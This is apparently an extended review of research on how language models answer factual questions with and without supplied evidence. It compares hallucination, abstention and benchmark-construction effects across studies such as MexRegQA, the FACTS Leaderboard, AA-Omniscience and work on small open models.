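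Shared failures are a sensible place to look for faulty items. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. The other 39% had correct labels, so a shared failure doesn't prove that an item is faulty. These rates can't be applied directly to questions about regulation, but they suggest that a blind audit should check a result of 16 faults in 16 failures.

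Cleaning a test in this way doesn't always lead to perfect scores. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, inspected every question that at least one leading model had failed in samples from 15 benchmarks. They found problems with up to about 30% of the reading comprehension questions. After they removed or corrected the faulty questions, no model tested in January 2025 scored perfectly on most of the benchmarks. The inspectors had evidently kept many of the questions that models failed, whereas the agents in MexRegQA kept none that either of the two audited models had failed.

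*Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, recommends that experts who have to construct a standard of truth do so independently of the results of the test under study. It also warns against re-checking only the cases where two tests disagree. In its worked example, two tests agreed on 211 of 220 patients, but both were wrong about seven of those 211. Hu and colleagues avoided selective re-checking by labelling the evidence for all 135 questions, but they did not keep the labelling independent of the results.

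### The effect of the different instructions

The grounded prompt instructed the models to answer every question, while the closed-book prompt allowed them to abstain. As explained earlier, this mismatch can inflate the evidence gap.

Hu and colleagues checked this by giving ten models both prompts on the 56 questions with no passage. For eight models, the scores did not differ significantly. The other two did better when they had to answer, Qwen3.8-27B by 12.5 points and Claude Sonnet 5 by 10.7. If the same were true of the 98 questions, Claude Sonnet 5's gap would shrink from 78 points to about 67. The mismatch therefore can't account for most of the gap, although running the check on the 98 questions would have been better.

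The paired results count only correct answers, so Qwen3.6-27B's 74 closed-book misses could be false answers, abstentions or a mix of the two. The results therefore show how much the evidence improved accuracy, but not how many hallucinations it prevented.

### Machine marking and short passages

AI did most of the work that people would normally check. Agents labelled the evidence, language models marked the answers, and Claude models served as auditors, judges and test subjects. Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b both helped mark their own replies, though gpt-oss-120b still came last. All three judges agreed on 89–96% of the questions, depending on the model, but they could have made the same mistakes.

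The one attempt at human marking failed. A coauthor returned a file with marks for 40 answers, but later reported that he had skipped three and found many of the questions hard to understand. Hu and colleagues no longer treat the file as evidence that people agree with the judges. They haven't released the questions, passages and replies yet, so nobody outside the project can check the marks.

The passages were short, and some questions may have been easy to match to them. Hu and colleagues wrote 69 of the 192 questions from text already in their collection, so those questions may share wording with the passages. Joren and colleagues found that, on harder questions, models still gave a fair number of wrong answers when the context was sufficient.

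Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, measured how much of the benefit of evidence survives in a longer text. Let N be the score with no evidence, G the score with only the relevant evidence and L the score with the same evidence inside a longer text. The share of the benefit that the model recovers is:

recovered share = (L − N) / (G − N)

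For example, a model that scores 24 with no evidence, 98 with a short passage and 80 with a full document recovers 56 of the 74 points, or 76%. The measure is meaningful only if the evidence helps. In a sample from HotpotQA, the evidence didn't help in about a quarter of the groups of similar questions, mostly because the models could already answer many of them from memory.

On invented material, Qwen2.5-14B recovered nearly all of the benefit with 4,000 tokens of text, 60% with 8,000, 30% with 16,000 and 16% with 32,000. Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B declined to similar levels. When a search program extracted the relevant evidence first, Qwen2.5-14B recovered the full benefit at every length. These are small, fairly old models, and newer ones may do much better, but the results show that a model can read short passages almost perfectly and still fail on long documents.

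Long inputs may reduce accuracy even when a model can find the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reports that Llama 3.1 8B could recite the relevant text exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems in inputs of 30,000 tokens. Its accuracy on those problems was still 24.2% lower than with short inputs. GPT-4o lost only one percentage point in a milder version of the test, in which the inputs were padded with blank space.

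### What a repeat should change

MexRegQA gives good evidence that these models can answer factual questions from a short passage containing the answer, and that they need the passage for most of the questions. The smallest model had 27 billion parameters, so the results don't apply to much smaller ones. The exact scores of 97–100% are less certain, because the audit removed every question that the two audited models had failed.

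The most important change would be to relabel the evidence without showing the auditors any of the models' answers, and have a specialist in Mexican regulation check a sample of the labels. If the set of 98 questions changed little, the concern about selection would mostly disappear. New questions, labelled before any model answers them, would be a stronger test.

Both conditions should also let the models abstain, the judges should come from outside the model families being tested, and a qualified person should grade a sample of the replies.

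A repeat also needs harder conditions, because seven perfect scores don't show which models are better. Hu and colleagues could keep the same questions, place each passage inside the full regulation it came from, and calculate the recovered share. They could also alter the deadline or amount in each passage and ask the models to answer from the text. Even the best model in the matched comparison answered only 36 of the 98 questions correctly closed-book. Claude Fable 5 seems able to answer about 65, so it would be the most interesting model to test this way.

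## How frontier models differ

The models in MexRegQA were almost equally good at reading a short passage and differed mainly in what they remembered. With longer documents and longer answers, leading models differ in both reading and recall. The best evidence is the FACTS Leaderboard, a suite of four tests that Google DeepMind (2025) announced on December 9 with scores for 15 models. The tests cover closed-book questions, questions about a supplied document, web search, and questions about images.

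### What the two tests ask

The closed-book test has 2,104 short factual questions, half of which Google keeps private. Many are worded like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" (Corpus Christi, Texas). Cheng and colleagues chose them in four steps:

1. They collected questions that reflected the interests of many users, favouring the least common topics.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question with a search tool. They kept a question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the answer.
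3. Five open-weight models answered closed-book. If any of the five got a question right, the researchers dropped it.
4. Three people checked each remaining question and answer. A question stayed only if they found a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact.

All 15 models in the results are proprietary, so none was among the five that had to fail a question for it to be included. Google's models may have had a slight advantage, because Gemini helped choose the questions and graded the replies.

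For the grounded test, people wrote requests about documents on finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. The model has to answer a question about the document, summarise it or rewrite it, using only the information it contains. One request, about a document on federal marijuana prosecutions, is "What did the first circuit conclude?" The writers avoided requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or creative writing. A response counts as accurate only if it deals with the request and contains no unsupported claims.

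The table gives results in percent. The "wrong" column counts every reply that was neither correct nor an abstention, so it includes a few that the grader couldn't classify.

| Model | Closed-book: correct | Closed-book: abstained | Closed-book: wrong | Grounded: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 1.9 | 34.9 | 74.2 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 7.9 | 33.5 | 54.7 |
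| o3 | 57.1 | 1.9 | 41.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 13.3 | 30.9 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 | 3.8 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 | 11.3 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2 | 29.9 | 36.9 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 5.1 | 64.2 | 69.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 14.0 | 55.4 | 62.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.0 | 31.3 | 39.7 | 61.8 |
| o4 mini | 20.5 | 10.5 | 69.0 | 29.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.4 | 45.1 | 34.5 | 56.1 |
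| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 | 58.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 14.4 | 69.8 | 43.1 |

Most of the accuracy scores have a margin of error of about two points. Across the 15 models, the correlation between closed-book and grounded scores is only about 0.33, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the closed-book questions, but 5 points lower when given documents.

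### Smaller models mostly lose memory

The results include four pairs of models, each with a leading model and a smaller or cheaper one from the same company. Two pairs are from OpenAI, one is from Google and one is from xAI. The next table adds the scores from the FACTS search test, in which every model used the same search engine.

| Larger and smaller model | Closed-book | With web search | With a document |
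|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 55.8 → 16.0 | 77.7 → 67.9 | 69.6 → 58.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 63.2 → 30.7 | 63.9 → 60.0 | 74.2 → 69.9 |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | 58.6 → 15.8 | 75.3 → 67.3 | 54.7 → 43.1 |
| o3 and o4 mini | 57.1 → 20.5 | 74.8 → 66.2 | 36.2 → 29.3 |

In all four pairs, the smaller model scored 33–43 points lower closed-book but only 4–12 points lower with a document. The gap was also small, at 4–10 points, on the search test, which uses short answers marked against a reference, as the closed-book test does. The smaller gap with a document is therefore not just a result of how FACTS marks long answers.

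Abstention complicates the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini declined to answer two-thirds of the closed-book questions and was right on about half of those it attempted. It could probably have answered more questions correctly if it had guessed on the rest. The other three small models abstained on only 5–14% of questions. Even if they had answered all of those correctly, each would still have been at least 26 points behind its larger counterpart, so missing or inaccessible knowledge must explain most of the difference.

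These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because companies rarely publish parameter counts and the models in a pair may also differ in training. For example, o4 mini belongs to a later series than o3.

The Claude models fit this pattern less well. Claude 4.5 Opus, the more capable model in its family, scored within two points of Claude 4.5 Sonnet on both tests. The main difference was that Opus abstained less than half as often. It answered 55% of the closed-book questions incorrectly, compared with 40% for Sonnet, and answered almost no more of them correctly.

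### Why Claude 4.5 Opus and o3 have opposite strengths

Claude 4.5 Opus scored 26 points higher than o3 with documents and 26 points lower without them. Differences in stored knowledge, tendency to abstain and training to follow a source could all contribute.

Abstention can't explain the whole closed-book difference between Opus and o3. Even if Opus had correctly answered every question it skipped, it would have scored about 45%, still 12 points below o3. On the questions each model attempted, Opus was right 35.5% of the time and o3 58.2%. Opus therefore either stores fewer of these facts or retrieves them less reliably.

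More reasoning might help with recall, as Calderon and colleagues found for other models. FACTS labels Sonnet, but not Opus, as a "Thinking" model, so the two may have had different settings. But Fan and colleagues found that raising Opus's reasoning effort from low to high barely changed its hallucination rate on legal questions, which stayed at 45–46%. Although that was a different task, the result gives little reason to expect that more reasoning would close a gap this large.

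A larger model can probably store more facts. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, suggested this as a reason for Grok 4's high accuracy on another closed-book test, noting that Elon Musk had put the model's size at 3 trillion parameters. The four pairs above are consistent with this explanation, but it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of training data without knowing how large the rival models are.

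Model families also differed in how often they abstained. The Claude models abstained on 14–45% of the closed-book questions, the Gemini models on 1–5%, and the OpenAI models on 2–68%. Abstention affects how often a model hallucinates. Claude 4 Sonnet answered far fewer questions correctly than o3 but also gave fewer wrong answers (35% against 41%).

The FACTS questions all concern real facts on unpopular topics, and models may be especially likely to guess on such questions. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about invented artworks and papers, and about obscure real ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and give false answers about the real ones. The researchers suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of an obscure subject, which is enough to prompt a guess.

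Abstention rates explain little of the difference in grounded scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both abstained on 1.9% of the closed-book questions, but Gemini had the highest grounded score and o3 the second lowest.

Training is the most plausible explanation for o3's low grounded score, and a comparison with GPT-5, another OpenAI model, supports it. The two scored about the same on the closed-book test, but GPT-5 scored 33 points higher with documents. GPT-5 was also one of the two judges on the grounded test, but the self-preference measured in earlier work, about three points, is far too small to explain the gap. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 more heavily to keep to a source, though the scores alone can't confirm that. The improvement did not carry over to GPT-5.1, which did much worse than GPT-5 on both tests.

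It is also possible that o3 reads documents well but fails the all-or-nothing marking because it adds too many claims that aren't in them. The image test is weak evidence for this. o3 covered the essential facts slightly more often than GPT-5 (62% against 60%), but more of its answers contained a contradiction (44% against 35%). But Claude 4.5 Opus had contradictions in 49% of its answers and still did much better than o3 with documents. Counting the supported and unsupported claims in each grounded response would be a better test.

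### Why subtracting the scores doesn't give the evidence gap

The grounded and closed-book tests differ in almost everything besides whether the model is given a document, so subtracting one score from the other does not measure the evidence gap. The grounded score minus the closed-book score is +42 points for GPT-5 mini, +31 for Claude 4.5 Opus, −7 for Gemini 3 Pro and −21 for o3. If these were evidence gaps, o3 would be much worse at answering questions when it has the right document.

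The closed-book and grounded tests use different questions, so there is no way to tell whether a document corrected a particular closed-book mistake. Closed-book answers are names or numbers checked against a reference answer, while a long grounded response fails if it contains a single claim the documents don't support, even a true one. A model could answer every closed-book question correctly and still score poorly with documents because it kept adding details from memory.

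The closed-book questions are also unusually hard by design, since five models had to fail each one for it to be included. This lowers closed-book scores by an unknown amount and makes documents appear to help more.

A similar test shows how much this kind of selection can matter. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced OpenAI's 4,326 SimpleQA questions to 1,000. The original set was repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and some of its reference answers were wrong. The researchers measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score after each step of the reduction. F1 is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly.

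Balancing the topics and answer types left 1,218 questions, on which Gemini's F1 was 54.0. Removing questions with conflicting sources and accepting a range of values for numerical answers raised it to 58.4. The 73 easiest questions, which leading models had all answered correctly, were then dropped to leave more room for improvement. This lowered Gemini's score to 55.6, although neither the model nor its answers had changed.

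The drop is close to the expected size. If Gemini answered about 58% of 1,073 questions correctly, removing 73 that it got right would leave it with about 55% correct on the remaining 1,000. The FACTS filter was much stricter because it removed any question that at least one of the five models answered correctly.

A tester could use FACTS to compare closed-book and grounded answering on the same questions. Each closed-book question comes with a Wikipedia page that people have checked for the answer, so the tester could ask it again with the relevant part of that page. The gap between the two scores would still be larger than for ordinary questions.

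### What changed in 2026

In March 2026, a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko reported that GPT-5.2 led the grounded test with 76.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the closed-book test with 78.9%. Both scores were only about two points above the best from December. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also had the newsletter's highest average across the four FACTS tests, at 67.7%, but Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 68.8% in December, so the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable.

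Artificial Analysis has tested newer models on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test covering business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The company released version 1.1 in October 2026, after removing questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy, a net score and a hallucination rate. The net score ranges from −100 to 100. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise abstaining, so 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

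The hallucination rate is:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

The AA-Omniscience rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer fully correctly, whereas the rate used earlier was the share of wrong answers among all questions. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, 10 wrongly and 5 partly correctly, and abstains on 25, its rate is 10% by the earlier measure and 10/40, or 25%, by AA-Omniscience.

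Before the latest releases, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate at 4%. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its scale implies, the published figures are enough to work out the rest of the results for two of the models:

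| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Correct | About 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | About 5% | About 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | About 69% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon. When it couldn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer, whereas Gemini 4 Carbon usually abstained or gave a partial answer. Fable 5.1 would be more useful to someone who can check each answer, but Gemini 4 Carbon would be safer otherwise.

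A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on AA-Omniscience accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. These ranks indicate that both models know a lot, but they don't measure how often the models guess.

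The behavior of each company's models seems to have changed within a year. When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above 0. Anthropic's models led because of their low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well mainly because of their accuracy. A year later, Anthropic's Fable models led on accuracy, and Google's models had some of the lowest hallucination rates. Applying the same formula to the FACTS results gives Gemini 3 Pro a hallucination rate of about 94%, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience. The two tests used different questions and prompts, but the difference is so large that Google probably made its models abstain more often. A description of how "Claude" or "Gemini" behaves can therefore be out of date by the next release.

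Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the high scores. Across 86 models, the average difference between scores on the public and private questions in version 1.1 was only 0.2 points.

### How web search compares with gold evidence

Testing a model with search is closer to how many people use these systems, but the model may not find the right passage. HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, tests models with and without search in conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. It has 950 opening questions, and another model adds two follow-ups to each. Except in programming, the tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims.

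A judge fetches the source, including the full text of PDFs where possible, and checks a sample of the claims. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions and scores each response as a whole.

The table gives hallucination rates for the two models tested both ways. GPT-5.2 was in its "thinking" mode.

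| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude 4.5 Opus, no search | Claude 4.5 Opus, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and lowered GPT-5.2's by less than a third. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases and Claude's on programming rose slightly with search, though both increases are small enough to be noise.

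Claude did worse than GPT-5.2 from memory but better with search, which resembles its results on FACTS. But Claude also cited more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of which were PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results. Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference in how well the sources supported the models' claims.

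Larger models did better in this test too. Without search, the average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Among the Claude 4.5 models, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. Unlike on FACTS, Opus did better than Sonnet.

Search reduced faulty references by a larger proportion than it reduced unsupported claims. On the research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, and the share not supported by their source from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude, those shares fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and from 83.9% to 29.5%.

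GPT-5.2 could usually name a real paper but often got its contents wrong. It may have seen only the abstract or a search snippet and filled in the rest, or it may have read the relevant passage and misreported it. Giving both models the full text of the same papers would show which of these happened.

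## How small open models use the evidence

In the FACTS results, small commercial models recalled far less than large ones but were only somewhat worse at answering from documents. People also run much smaller open models, some with under a billion parameters, on laptops and phones. These models store few facts, so a good passage could help them most. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, argues that they mostly fail to use the passages they are given. But three of the same models each answered more than 85% of the questions correctly when other researchers gave them a different kind of passage.

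### Pandey's results

Pandey tested SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. The models answered with no passage, with search results, and in some runs with an "oracle" passage that was supposed to contain the answer. A program searched for each oracle passage among 500,000 Wikipedia passages of about 100 words each, looking for one that contained the reference answer as a string. It found a match for 756 questions, and the main results cover only those.

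| Measure | SmolLM2 360M | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct closed-book | 1.3% | 9.0% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Gain rate with matched passage | 0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Loss rate with matched passage | 100% | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.6% |
| Evidence gap | −1.3 points | +4.0 points | +4.9 points | +4.2 points |

The gaps follow from the other three rows by the formula given earlier. SmolLM2's loss rate rests on only 11 questions.

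Pandey concludes that models of this size can't make proper use of evidence, and that adding search often lowers their accuracy. Pandey bases the claim about search on runs in which the Qwen models scored 1.6 to 2.9 points lower with search results than without. But the top five results contained the answer string for only about a quarter of the questions. (Pandey's overall figure of 16.3% seems to include 500 questions from a third collection, for which the search found nothing.) With the matched passages, the Qwen models show a small net gain in Pandey's figures.

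### Why the matched passages are weak evidence

A passage can contain the answer string without answering the question, as in the footbridge example. Pandey's passages came from about 2% of Wikipedia, with articles chosen effectively at random. Each Natural Questions item comes from one Wikipedia page, so the sample should include the right page for only about 10 of the 500 questions. Most HotpotQA questions need two pages, and the sample should include both for fewer than one question in 500. Other pages can state the same facts, but probably not for most of the 756 questions.

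Of the 1,000 questions, 756 had at least one passage containing the answer string. The best search method ranked such a passage in its top 20 for about 344 of them. For the other 412, more than half, it ranked every such passage lower, which also suggests that many of those passages were about something else.

For NanoKnow, Gu and colleagues used a language model to check the passages that contained an answer string, and removed about a tenth of the Natural Questions items that had such a match. Those matches came from the top 100 search results in a collection of 97 million documents. Pandey used a far smaller collection and no such check, so the share of false matches is probably much higher. Pandey dropped the lowest-scoring 15% of passages and found almost no change, but dropping them wouldn't help if most of the remaining passages were irrelevant too.

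For the 1.5B and 3B models, the matched passages caused about as many losses as the search results. False matches could also explain this, since the two conditions would give similar results if most of the matched passages were irrelevant. Pandey instead infers that adding any text does the harm, whatever its quality.

Exact-match scoring lowered the results further. When asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, the 3B model replied that, according to the context, construction ran from 1887 to 1889. The program marked this wrong because the expected answer was "1889". Accepting wordy and partly matching answers would raise the 7B model's gain rate from 14.6% to about 21%. It would probably also lower the loss rates, because a question counted as "known" only if the closed-book answer had matched exactly, and models tend to give longer replies when they have a passage.

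Exact-match scoring can penalize small models especially heavily. In the altered-passage test by Yu and colleagues, Alpaca-7B scored 18.7% by exact match and 56.7% by the entailment checker, while GPT-4 scored 54.1% and 81.3%.

Other weaknesses matter less. Pandey labelled questions as known after a single closed-book run, but when *HACK* retested known questions with new prompts, only 3–14% of the answers were wrong, well below 42%. Pandey also compressed the four models in the table to 4 bits per parameter, which may have made them worse at using passages. Llama 3.1 8B ran uncompressed and also did worse with search results (at most 17.5%, against 24.0% without), but Pandey never gave it the matched passages, so its results can't confirm the main finding.

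The study does show that loosely related text can make small models abandon correct answers, and that larger models do so less often. In a pilot, the search results contained the answer string for 70 questions. The 3B model got 26 of these right with no passage but only 20 with the results, even with a prompt to use the context only if it helped. Some of this drop may reflect real harm from the search results, although the sample is small and exact match may again have penalised longer answers.

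### Better passages for the same models

In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models on questions about the day's news. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions from articles published in the previous 24 hours, and each model answered with and without the article. The results come from March 22, 2025, so most of the answers were too recent for the models to have learned. Students who tried 100 of the questions got 10 right before reading the articles and all 100 afterwards.

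The table shows results for the version in which models write a short answer. The judge was instructed to accept only answers that matched the reference wording, so lenient marking is unlikely to explain the high scores.

| Model | Closed-book | With the article | Evidence gap (points) | Lowest possible gain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.5% | 70.9% | 66 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.0% | 85.5% | 79 | 84% |
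| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.0% | 86.9% | 80 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4% | 89.6% | 80 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.4% | 84.7% | 74 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.4% | 91.0% | 80 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 90.9% | 77 | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.8% | 74.7% | 72 | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.2% | 86.6% | 81 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 82.9% | 80 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.1% | 90.1% | 74 | 88% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.6% | 70.1% | 65 | 69% |
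| Gemma 3 4B | 10.5% | 86.1% | 76 | 84% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.2% | 89.8% | 76 | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.2% | 89.8% | 73 | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.2% | 84.5% | 79 | 84% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 12.8% | 90.6% | 78 | 89% |

The last column is the gap divided by the share of questions the model missed closed-book. It equals the gain rate if the article never turned a right answer into a wrong one. If it sometimes did, the true gain rate was higher.

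The three Qwen models that Pandey also tested corrected at least 84–89% of their closed-book misses, compared with 10–15% in Pandey's study. These models can evidently use a passage that answers the question.

The multiple-choice version also puts an upper limit on the loss rate. Qwen2.5 7B chose correctly 50.0% of the time without the article and 95.2% with it. Even if every error with the article fell on a question the model had answered correctly without it, the loss rate would be only about 10%. The same calculation gives limits of 12% for the 3B model and 22% for the 1.5B. These limits are far below Pandey's 42–57%, although lucky guesses count as right answers here and choosing an option is easier than writing an answer.

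Li and colleagues also report a sharp cutoff in reading ability. On multiple-choice questions, models with a billion parameters or fewer scored only 55–59% when given the article, while every larger model scored above 90%. They suggest that the smallest models can't parse the text well enough. But the same small models scored 70–75% when they wrote their own answers, even though guessing should help more with multiple choice. So some of the cutoff probably reflects trouble with the multiple-choice format, such as choosing a plausible wrong option.

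*OKBench* is easy in some respects. GPT-4.1 wrote each question from the article, so the two probably share wording, and the article always contains the answer word for word.

### Questions that people wrote

*Bactrainus* (2025) gives models the supporting facts that HotpotQA's writers marked. The scores are apparently exact match and F1.

| Model | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1 | 74.5 |
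| Gemma 2 9B | 57.1 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 51.6 | 63.0 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 46.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 22.2 | 52.0 |

These scores are well below those on *OKBench*, probably because the questions require models to combine facts. They are also well above Pandey's. Given a matched passage, Qwen2.5 7B scored 16.9% exact match on the HotpotQA questions it had missed closed-book. The *Bactrainus* scores include questions that the models could already answer, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The table has no closed-book scores, so an evidence gap can't be calculated from it. Mistral's low exact-match score and much higher F1 suggest that it often gave wordy answers.

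NanoKnow provides grounded and closed-book results for Natural Questions and SQuAD. The table averages a judge's scores across the versions of nanochat at each size. It covers only questions whose answers appear in the models' training data.

| Size | Natural Questions: closed-book | Natural Questions: web passage | SQuAD: closed-book | SQuAD: web passage | SQuAD: original passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
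| 561M | 0.9% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| 1.9B | 22.5% | 48.4% | 17.1% | 54.6% | 73.8% |
| 2.2B | 27.7% | 52.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% | 76.8% |

Although the web passages contained the answer and had passed the automatic check, the two larger model sizes scored another 19 points higher on the same questions with SQuAD's original passages. The choice of passage can therefore matter far more than a modest increase in model size.

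Irrelevant text did less harm here than in Pandey's study. A distractor alone lowered the accuracy of one 1.9B version on Natural Questions from 22.6% to 19.4%. Distractors did more harm when the right passage was also present. The model scored 49.2% with that passage alone and 37.8% when four distractors separated it from the question.

Park, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE*, built a set of 7,560 questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer with a passage but not without one. This confirms that an 8B model can use evidence in thousands of cases, but not how often it does so, because they discarded the questions the model got wrong even with the passage. Testing Llama 3.1 8B on this set would also exaggerate the gap between its accuracy with and without evidence.

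Even human-selected gold passages may not suit every model equally. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared them with passages chosen separately for Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. Each model did best with the passages chosen for it and usually second best with the human-selected ones. But the study chose a passage for a model only if adding it had changed that model's answer from wrong to right, so the method guaranteed much of this advantage. Human-selected passages are still the fairer choice for comparing models.

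There is less to compare for biomedical questions because BioASQ ranks submitted systems, which may combine several models and search methods, so its results don't isolate model size. *Overview of BioASQ 2025* (2025) reports that the best yes/no scores were almost as high without the experts' documents as with them. The 2026 results followed the same pattern.

Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) compared model sizes in *DAHL*, but only on closed-book answers. They split long biomedical answers into separate claims and checked each with a web-connected model. Among Qwen2 models, the share of true claims rose from 76.1% at 0.5B to 88.7% at 7B, then only to 90.0% at 72B. This score doesn't measure whether an answer was complete or relevant, so the 72B model may still have known much more than the 7B model.

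### Training a model without names

An ordinary model always has some memorized knowledge when it reads a passage. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained models with very little. A program replaced the names in their training text with codes such as PERSON184, using the same code for a name throughout a document. A model might therefore read that PERSON184 was born in a certain coded city, but it would not learn who the person was or which city it was. Dates and numbers stayed in the text, and the program missed about 10–13% of the names.

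For each of these models, Cohen and colleagues trained a standard model of the same design on the same amount of ordinary text. They then trained both kinds on example questions from each test. The models without names also received coded questions and passages, and a program restored the names in their answers. The table gives accuracy on SQuAD after the smallest training run, which used 2.5 billion tokens.

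| Model | Closed-book: standard | Closed-book: no names | With passage: standard | With passage: no names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 135M | 11.2% | 0.4% | 15.2% | 16.1% |
| SmolLM 360M | 18.6% | 0.9% | 20.3% | 22.0% |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 33.4% | 1.8% | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Llama 1B | 33.1% | 1.7% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3B | 39.7% | 1.9% | 50.5% | 53.9% |

Removing the names nearly eliminated closed-book recall, while accuracy with the passage rose slightly. For SmolLM 1.7B, the evidence gap (accuracy with the passage minus closed-book accuracy) grew by 35.5 points, from 22.5 to 58.0. Only 3.9 points of that increase came from higher accuracy with the passage, and the other 31.6 came from lower closed-book accuracy.

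The improvement was larger on HaluBench, a test of spotting unsupported answers, where the 1.7B model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 74.7%. The models were also better calibrated. Their expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.128 to 0.091 after the smallest training run and from 0.104 to 0.076 after the largest, which used 20 billion tokens.

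Cohen and colleagues also let the models withhold answers when their confidence was low. On LAMA, a test of simple facts, the models without names were right on 59.0% of the questions they answered, compared with 41.6% for the standard models. They answered fewer questions (about 47% against 60%, inferred from the averages) but still got slightly more of the whole set right (28.0% against 24.9%). Extra training in saying "I don't know" raised the share of given answers that were correct to 73.6% for the models without names and 52.7% for the standard models.

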